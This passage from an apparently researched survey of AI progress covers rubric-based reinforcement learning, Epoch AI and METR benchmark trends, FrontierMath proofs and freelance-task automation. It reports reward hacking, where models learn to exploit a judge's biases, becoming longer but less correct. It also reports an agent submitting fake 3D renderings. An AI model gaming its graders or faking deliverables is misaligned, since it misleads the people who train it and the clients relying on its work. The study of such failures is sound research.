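| Avoids treating the acid as ionic | 0.9 | yes | yes | no | yes |
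| Adds further detail | 0.3 | no | yes | no | no |
| Reward | | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Weight in training | | +0.67 | +1.24 | −0.64 | −1.27 |

The last row shows the rewards converted into GRPO weights, using their mean of 0.59 and standard deviation of 0.33. Most of this signal is sensible, but B receives nearly twice the weight of A, largely because it pretends to understand a meaningless word. The model that wrote the rubric had copied the mistake from the question.

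Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 16 answers per question and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The model scored 23.9% when the judge only gave each training answer a mark from 1 to 10. It scored 31.7% when the judge also had a reference answer for comparison, and 35.9% when the judge used a rubric based on the reference answer, so the reference answer alone accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. Rubrics written without a reference answer gave 32.0%, and human-written rubrics gave 34.8%.

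So the outside information in a reference answer seems to matter more than the checklist format. *RubricBench* (2026) also finds that rubrics a model writes for itself are still worse than human-written ones, even when the model uses more computing power to write them. In the main results of Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and graded the test, so the scores may partly reflect adaptation to that particular judge.

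### Comparing answers and self-critique

Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than scoring either one. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, used this in *Kimi K2* (2025), which combines RLVR with a "self-critique rubric reward" for open-ended tasks. According to a post by the blogger aakashkumarnain, also titled *Kimi K2*, Moonshot first trained the model on preference data so that it could act as a critic. For each open-ended request, the model writes several responses and compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics, some written by people. The resulting ranking determines the reward.

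DigitalOcean, a cloud company, says in its guide to the model that the core rubrics cover clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity. Two further rules forbid the model from opening with praise or justifying its response. Either habit could make a judge favor a response without improving its content.

A critic that never receives outside information could drift along with the model it rewards. Moonshot therefore keeps training the critic on tasks with verifiable answers, hoping that better judgement there carries over to tasks without them. The results it highlights, such as 65.8% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, are for the whole model on largely checkable work, so they provide little evidence of whether self-critique improved writing.

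*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) isolates the effect of self-critique more cleanly. A 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 72.26% of tasks when it wrote the rubrics and scored itself, about the same as when a frontier model did both (73.10%). After training in rubric writing, it reached 74.84%. But that training used verified outcomes, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to judge itself where a verifier exists, not whether its judgement would be sound on an essay.

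### How a model learns to please the judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

$$\text{score}=\text{true quality}+\text{bias}+\text{noise}$$

Noise, such as a verifier's random errors, mostly averages out, and a bias that raises every score equally doesn't affect the comparison between answers. A bias is dangerous when it depends on something the model can change, such as length or a confident tone. In this account, reward hacking means that training increases the part of the score that comes from bias.

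Even a tiny bias in the judge can matter. If two answers are equally good but the judge gives the longer one 0.61 and the shorter one 0.60, GRPO gives the longer answer a weight of +1 and the shorter −1, the same weights they would get from scores of 0.9 and 0.1. So when a model's answers to a question are all about equally good, the judge's small preferences can dominate the training signal.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model trained on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards, and three stronger models from different companies checked its verdicts. On the medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the training checkpoints. GPT-4o-mini typically erred by giving full credit when an answer met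 only one of two requirements, or by crediting a claim that the answer only implied. HealthBench scores rose at first, then lost a quarter of their gain while the training reward kept rising.

A better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, kept the rejected share between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. The problem remained because the rubrics themselves were incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three strong judges to compare answers from before and after this training. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when not given it. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

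About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% went to correctness or to things an answer should avoid. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than foreseeing every way it could be wrong or bloated. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a stock sentence telling the patient to see a doctor can satisfy a safety criterion without any reasoning about safety. More penalties might help, though Gunjal and colleagues found that removing machine-written criteria about errors to avoid left their score unchanged.

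*RubricArmor* (2026) traces the problem to before rubrics, citing a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that training against a learned reward model eventually lowers the score from a more trusted one. *RubricArmor* proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that the model has no fixed list to learn. It measures success by the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge. A laboratory that trains the strongest model has no stronger judge, so it would need people to do this check.

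### When people judge the result

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, ran perhaps the most careful human evaluation. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans for goals that another model extracted from published papers, along with grading rubrics. A frozen copy of the original Qwen model graded the plans. Only the grader could see the rubrics, which made grading easier than planning.

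The researchers then recruited 25 machine-learning experts, who spent 225 hours comparing plans the model wrote before and after training for 100 research goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70.0% of the time. Average scores rose modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

| Question to the experts | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
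| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is the more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The gains therefore held when human experts judged the plans, but the plans also showed a milder form of the fault that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Goel and colleagues had capped the plans at 750 words because early versions grew much longer. The cap controlled length, but the plans still became more complicated. Goel and colleagues also used the version from step 100 of training, because after about 120 steps the model's own grades kept rising while those of a stronger judge began to diverge. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' view of which would lead to better results remains a prediction.

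Model judges agreed only loosely with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). They may detect an average improvement across many plans, but they are unreliable for judging any single plan.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports a smaller blind test. Three evaluators compared 30 pairs of research reports, one from an 8-billion-parameter model trained with rubrics tied to evidence and one from a rival model of the same size. The new model won 12 comparisons, tied 10 and lost 8. If the two models were equally good, the new one would still win at least 12 of the 20 untied comparisons about a quarter of the time, so this is little evidence of an overall advantage. The result is stronger for factual support, the quality the training targeted most directly, with 15 wins and 7 losses.

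### Carry-over or simply more kinds of task

Only a test on tasks left out of training can show whether a model's gains carry over or come from practising more kinds of task. Those tasks should also differ from the training tasks in kind, not just in subject. Goel and colleagues trained a model only on medical research plans, and it improved by a relative 15% on machine-learning plans, as scored by model judges. The gains carried over between subjects, but the same seven general guidelines, such as giving a specific solution and justifying it, applied to every field. The model may therefore have learned what scores well in any research plan. The result does not show that it would improve at a different kind of task, such as writing a speech.

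Almost any reinforcement learning could improve a base model's conversation by drawing out abilities it already had, so starting from a model that already converses well would be a harder test. A comparison run with random rewards would also help, because random rewards alone improved an earlier Qwen model's mathematics. The controlled study by Huan and colleagues and the main comparison by Yin and colleagues both started from Qwen base models, and neither included a run with random rewards.

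| Study | Trained only on checkable tasks | Tested on open-ended work | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Yin and colleagues | Yes, in some runs | Yes | No |
| Gunjal and colleagues | No | Yes | No, but doctors wrote the test criteria |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Goel and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | No | Yes | Yes |

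None of these experiments combines all three features. The closest, by Yin and colleagues, suggests that carry-over is real but limited, and that practice on the open-ended task itself produces larger gains. On that evidence, broad improvement would depend mainly on how many kinds of work developers can build tasks and trustworthy judges for, and extra mathematics problems would do little to improve performance on other kinds of work. The main reason for caution is that the models in these training experiments had at most 32 billion parameters. A frontier model that already writes and reasons well might carry over more of what it learns, or have less left to gain.

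## What benchmark series show about acceleration and plateaus

Experiments on small models give only limited evidence about what frontier models will do. Benchmark results for frontier models now cover several years, long enough to check whether progress has sped up, slowed or stopped.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The most systematic check is Epoch AI's April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which tracks models on four measures. Two are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, which follows a straight line if the doubling time is constant. Epoch AI built the other two using much the same statistics as the ECI. One combines several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and the other uses WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for classification problems.

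Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, where $t$ is the number of years since the first model in the series.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a+bt$ | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own starting level and pace |
| Piecewise line | One line, or lines that meet at a break | The pace changes at a date that the fit selects |
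| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | The pace creeps up |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | The pace rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$ | The pace rises at a rate set by $p$ |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | The pace grows by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | The score becomes infinite at date $t_0$ |

A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted the results of later models. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to data up to June 2024, predicted the results of the next six months and recorded the error. It repeated this through the series, adding one data point each time. It also tried four ways of selecting the data, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and checked whether dropping a few data points changed which curve predicted best.

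Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index clearly sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onward. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three measures. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

This is good evidence that the pace rose around late 2024, but weaker evidence about whether it is still rising, because several of the steepening curves also predicted well on individual measures, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. In early 2024 there were no reasoning models to fit a second line to, so the method would not have predicted the change. The split also doesn't identify a cause, because developers began to use more computing power for each answer, more reinforcement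 learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months.

On WeirdML, by contrast, a single straight line predicted the results best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also warns that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be easy to miss.

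The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI cautions that tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way. Progress on WeirdML, the fourth measure, followed a straight line, even though a program can score its tasks automatically. If that steady trend is real, the speed-up did not reach every such task, and it may have favoured the kinds of task that developers trained for. None of the four measures tests writing, advice or negotiation, so the study cannot show whether the acceleration was broad.

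### The capability index from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5

Epoch AI has since updated the ECI with models released up to the summer of 2026. It finds the frontier has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

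| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
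| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The one-off rise is visible at the end of 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored 7.5 points above Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best non-reasoning model of that month. At the older pace, a gain of that size would have taken about 15 months.

Since then the index has stayed close to a straight line. Adding 14 points a year to GPT-5.4 Pro's score from March 2026 gives 162.2 for the day in June when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. The agreement is partly luck, given how wide the intervals are. Fable 5's interval spans more than six points, equal to more than five months of progress at the current pace, so the ECI could not reliably detect a three-month pause.

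A moderate further speed-up is possible. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Part of the difference from Epoch AI's 14 points a year comes from the later starting date, since Epoch AI's values rise by 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's internal index sped up more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

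### METR's time horizons, and a suite that ran out of tasks

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Lee gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

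From GPT-4 to o1 the horizon doubled about every 6.4 months, and from o1 to Opus 4.6 about every 3.3 months. The second figure depends on the very uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6. But even at 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the horizon would have doubled every 4.7 months after o1. So if the earlier values are about right, the uncertainty in this one estimate is too small to account for the whole speed-up after 2024.

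The recent part of the curve is much less certain. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice the estimate of roughly 6 hours for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the interval for Opus 4.6 includes 6 hours. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact.

Time horizons are hard to measure for the strongest models because there are too few tasks that they fail. The original tasks ranged from 1 second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most took human contractors 8 hours or less. A model with a 16-hour horizon and one with a 60-hour horizon could both pass nearly all of them, and their results would look much the same. METR's January revision added tasks but didn't remove the limit. By May 2026 the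 measured horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, was up to 16 hours, the length of the longest original task.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI forecasts, objects to the claim that Mythos had "broken" the time-horizon graph. He points out that the suite runs out of tasks only at the 50% success level, and that requiring 80% or 95% success would leave plenty of room. Naam puts Mythos's 80% horizon at 4 hours, well within the suite's range. The 80% series is therefore the safer guide to the trend in early 2026, although it comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% series and shares some of its errors.

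In its update of 20 November 2026, METR added longer tasks to try to fix measurement problems at the top of the scale. Kinniment and colleagues report in their title that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's summary that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold each year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the original seven-month doubling time.

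So the exponential trend had not broken by November. But the new evidence has its own weakness, because it may rely on estimates of how long the added tasks take people. Newsroom America describes them as "estimated" to take far longer, and timing several experts on a week-long task is expensive. If estimates replace timings for the longest tasks, any errors in them directly affect the measured horizons of the strongest models.

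The update also includes tasks that depend on judgement. Models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests, was unsurprised by the results and said that much more work was needed. The results show that models are still weak at such tasks, but METR would need results for successive models on the same tasks, as it has for software, to find out whether they are improving.

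The ECI and the time horizon are not independent confirmations of the trend. Naam relays a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, this implies a doubling every 4.3 months, close to what METR measures. Such agreement is expected if both series mostly track the same skills.

### Three claims of a plateau

The autumn 2024 headlines that scaling was dead were about pretraining, and they were partly right. As thezvi noted, OpenAI's log-perplexity stalled until GPT-5.2. But models kept improving, and GPT-5.2 scored 27 points above GPT-4 on the ECI.

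The ECI does have a flat stretch, but it came earlier. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus nearly a year later, the record score rose by only 0.3 points. Measurement error may partly explain why the gain looks so small. Epoch AI's interval for the March version of GPT-4 is more than nine points wide, and the June 2023 version scored only 121.9, which is 4.6 points below Claude 3 Opus.

The flat stretch had ended before the headlines appeared. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, ten points above GPT-4. But people who used only OpenAI's standard model would have noticed little improvement, because the May, August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o scored 128.8, 129.1 and 129.4.

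GPT-4.5 disappointed buyers in February 2025, but it scored 8.3 points above the latest GPT-4o on the ECI, and no earlier non-reasoning model had scored higher than it did. The gain over GPT-4o was more than a year's progress at the pace of non-reasoning models. GPT-4.5 still scored five points below o1, a model released ten weeks earlier. The buyers' complaint was fair to the product but wrong about AI progress, since OpenAI's o3 reached 147.1 within two months.

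When GPT-5 was released in August 2025, people judged it largely by comparing it with forecasts. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported METR's results on the day they appeared. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for the previous best. Another commenter replied that this was strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in the *AI 2027* scenario, which put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of the year.

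The pace of progress estimated from GPT-5 alone depends heavily on the earlier model used for comparison. The gain over o3, released 113 days earlier, implies that the time horizon doubles every 197 days, slower than the 2024 trend. The gain over Grok 4, released 29 days before GPT-5, implies a doubling every 92 days. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) instead uses a longer run of models and calculates a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress had sped up somewhat, but without the very large jump that ryan_greenblatt had considered possible from scaling up reinforcement learning, which might have brought an 8-hour horizon by then.

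Both of his conclusions held up better than claims of a plateau. Bengio and colleagues judged in October 2025 that further improvement was more likely than a plateau, because the year's gains had mostly come without larger training runs. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, cites a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for it, more than double GPT-5's. The commenter was right that no model would reach an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, but Mythos Preview did so in early 2026.

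Each of the three claims was roughly right about something narrower than overall progress: the return on pretraining, one expensive model, and one very steep forecast. In the best available benchmark scores, only the flat year after GPT-4 looks like a plateau, and nothing in the earlier scores indicated that it was about to end.

### Ceilings and harnesses

The ECI formula shows how a benchmark's ceiling can look like a plateau in ability. Suppose a benchmark has a steepness of 1, and a model starts three units of capability below the benchmark's difficulty and improves by one unit every year.

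| Year | Score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | |
| 1 | 12% | 7 points |
| 2 | 27% | 15 points |
| 3 | 50% | 23 points |
| 4 | 73% | 23 points |
| 5 | 88% | 15 points |
| 6 | 95% | 7 points |

The model has improved at a constant pace, but the score seems to accelerate in the second year and plateau in the sixth. A new test can also be so hard that real improvements leave the score near zero.

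A long benchmark series has to join several tests. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, no single test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR combined three sets of tasks, including 66 tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and put them on one scale based on how long they take humans. Models will still reach the top of a combined scale unless someone keeps adding harder tests, as METR had to do in November.

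A score also depends on the harness, the software that feeds the model information, stores its notes and runs its tools. According to Epoch AI, METR used the same harness for most models in its original series and modified it slightly for o1 and o1-preview.

In its January 2026 revision, METR changed both the tasks and the evaluation software and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of 33 models. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were so wide that they could hide a sizeable effect from the changes. METR left out some of the oldest models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, because they would have needed significant changes to the harness. Readers therefore cannot use the revised series to compare the earliest and latest models under the same conditions.

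A better harness counts as AI progress if the question is what AI can do at work, because buyers use models with their tools. But testing whether training has produced a more capable model requires holding the harness fixed. Marcus argues that much of the recent advance in METR's series probably came from code interpreters, verification and harnesses. WeirdML's linear trend fits his view, since its set-up allows no external tools, but one short series is weak evidence.

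### Whether METR's tasks are a fair yardstick

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's series provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His first objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR openly acknowledges. A program scores all of them, so they leave little room for judgement. None requires dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few penalize mistakes. His second objection is that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers, a weakness he thinks METR has been less open about.

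The first objection is a good reason not to read the horizons as hours of ordinary office work. It would also undermine the trend if performance on messier tasks were not rising in parallel. The METR tasks that Witkin criticises cannot be used to check this, because they leave out the features that make tasks messy.

The second objection casts more doubt on the horizons than on the doubling time. Suppose METR's programmers, being unfamiliar with the tasks, take ten times as long as a specialist would, the largest gap Naam mentions. If this holds for tasks of every length, all horizons shrink by a factor of ten. The doubling time stays the same, and every milestone arrives 3.3 doublings later, or about 13 months at the four-month pace.

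The doubling time changes only if the error grows with task length. If specialists had no advantage on a one-minute task but were ten times faster on a 16-hour one, an apparent rise from 1 minute to 16 hours (9.9 doublings) would really be a rise to 96 minutes (6.6 doublings). A measured doubling time of four months would then correspond to a true one of six. Even in this extreme case, the horizon would grow fourfold a year. The bias would have to be far larger for Witkin's point about the sample to turn exponential growth into a plateau.

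Marcus goes further in *The latest AI scaling graph*, calling human time a flawed measure of difficulty. Models that could write substantial programs have failed at some tasks that take a person seconds, such as counting the letter *r* in "strawberry". He praises how carefully METR assembled its problems, but thinks this choice of scale undermines the whole graph. METR's method works as long as longer tasks are harder for models on average within its own suite. It doesn't justify applying a time horizon measured on software tasks to other work, where time and difficulty may be related differently.

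### Whether "faster" depends on the scale

Claims that AI progress is speeding up or levelling off require a scale on which each added unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better, because a small rise in score can reflect a large gain in capability, and a large rise can reflect a small one.

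Bengio and colleagues report that the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% between January and October 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, they rose from about 75% to 85% after December 2024. Two valid measures of progress rank these gains differently. Humanity's Last Exam had the larger gain in percentage points, at about 20 against 10. But the models eliminated about 40% of the remaining errors on GPQA Diamond, compared with 21% on Humanity's Last Exam.

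Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. A time horizon that doubles every four months curves upward when plotted in hours but forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On a scale that compresses long tasks even more, it would appear to slow down. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on the logarithmic scale, so it tested whether progress was faster than exponential. Someone who gives each extra hour equal weight would have found acceleration every year since 2019.

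A claim that models have stopped improving means that no new model beats the old record, so checking it only requires ranking the scores. Claude Fable 5 scores higher than GPT-5 whatever the units. Claims that progress is slowing or returns are shrinking do require equal units, so Lewis's argument applies fully to them.

The time lag between models reaching the same level is also the same on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. OpenAI's first reasoning models reached an ECI of 136.6 in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model reached that level until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. This lag supports the claim that reasoning models brought a real advance, though it is weaker evidence of how fast they improved afterwards.

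The upward bend of late 2024 is also hard to explain as an artefact of units. Removing it would require rescaling the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, each at exactly the level frontier models had reached when reasoning models arrived. A gradual speed-up would be much easier to remove by rescaling. This argument is reasonably strong for performance on these tests, but it cannot show that capability in general accelerated at the same time, because all three measures focus on mathematics and programming.

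A time horizon at least has a natural unit, hours of human work. A claim that the horizon has doubled can be checked, even if nobody knows whether going from one hour to two is as large an advance as going from one week to two. That uncertainty does not matter to someone who only wants to know when a model can take over a particular week-long job. Comparisons between fields are harder, because an hour of programming and an hour of negotiation may not be equally difficult for a model. It is safer to compare each field with its own earlier trend, on a scale chosen before anyone looks at the results.

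## How progress differs between domains and in real work

In July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of advanced mathematics. Fourteen months later, the best model solved nearly all of them. Over roughly the same period, the share of paid freelance projects that AI agents completed to a professional standard rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. A program can grade the mathematics, but people have to judge the freelance work, so these results give a rough comparison of progress on work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check.

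### FrontierMath and the proofs of autumn 2026

QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, rose from about 5% when the tier opened with 50 problems to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors explain little of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would still mean only about 9% on the rest.

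Since then, unsolved problems have been the better test. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* traces six months of results, starting in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are distributed.

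Alpöge published the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof also used. Lean's checking program has versions in several programming languages, which guards against bugs in any one of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, issued a joint certificate, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the checkers these organisations used come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument.

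A proof checker will also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Two independent tools therefore confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

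The certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, not the more general version that Alpöge says his method also proves, or either Navier–Stokes result. Many of OpenAI's October results came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians are still reading a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Masullo considers it far from ready, according to Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

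The Riemann proof has been formally checked, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that nobody yet fully understands it. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. Zvi reported in late November that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which may help people understand it sooner.

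Claude also had human help with the proof. Alpöge worked with it for about six weeks and steered it towards a promising combination of ideas, after which, by his account, Claude far outpaced him. The proof is still the clearest case of a verifier making AI output usable. Mathematicians could accept a 17-million-line argument within a day because Lean almost never passes a wrong step, whereas someone who commissions the design of a house has no comparable tool for checking it.

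### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025) describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, including data analysis, animation and architecture. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and the necessary files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

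| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), which also reports CAIS's claim that the rate doubles every three months. The start and end values imply a similar doubling time of about 3.1 months. But this estimate depends heavily on the top model. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%. Without the top model, the doubling time would be about four months. The doubling must also stop soon, because the rate cannot exceed 100%.

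Part of the jump in July came from the harness. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on CAIS's July results, describes a loop in which a second agent opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends them back for revision until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more. It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects before US export controls interrupted the evaluation. Even if it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%.

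The critic in that loop is a substitute verifier, and CAIS's tests show that such verifiers are still unreliable. CAIS tried replacing its human evaluators with AI judges calibrated on older models. The judges overstated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about 2.5-fold. The human evaluators had put GPT-5.5's rate at 6.3%, according to The Decoder. If an AI judge passes nearly three times as many projects as people do, people would have rejected almost two-thirds of the work it passes. In one 3D project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. A laboratory that used these judges in training would often reward such fakes.

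Despite these weak judges, agents improved at work that programs can't reliably grade. Their best results were in audio, images such as logos, written reports, and finding and organising data. The freelance results no longer support the description in The Decoder's late 2025 article *OpenAI promises a "much better version" of its Olympic math gold model*, which called progress in less verifiable areas such as creative work stalled.

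### Writing and professional advice

The evidence on prose is much thinner. In his late-November roundup, Zvi still called AI models remarkably bad at writing. He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who gave models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel and asked for what came next. She found that they wrote better when asked to predict the text than when asked to write it, and that Astra was far ahead of the others. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, called Google's Gemini 4 Neon great at writing. These are the opinions of a few experienced users, and they include no starting score from which to calculate a rate of improvement.

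High scores on medical tests are weak evidence that a model gives real patients good advice. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* (2026), an article on Stanford University's annual survey of AI, cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, nearly half of which relied on exam-style questions and only 5% of which used real clinical data. Stanford's survey also found that models are much better at answering science questions than at doing research. The best models scored 93% on GPQA's science questions but below 20% on a test of replicating astrophysics papers.

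### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

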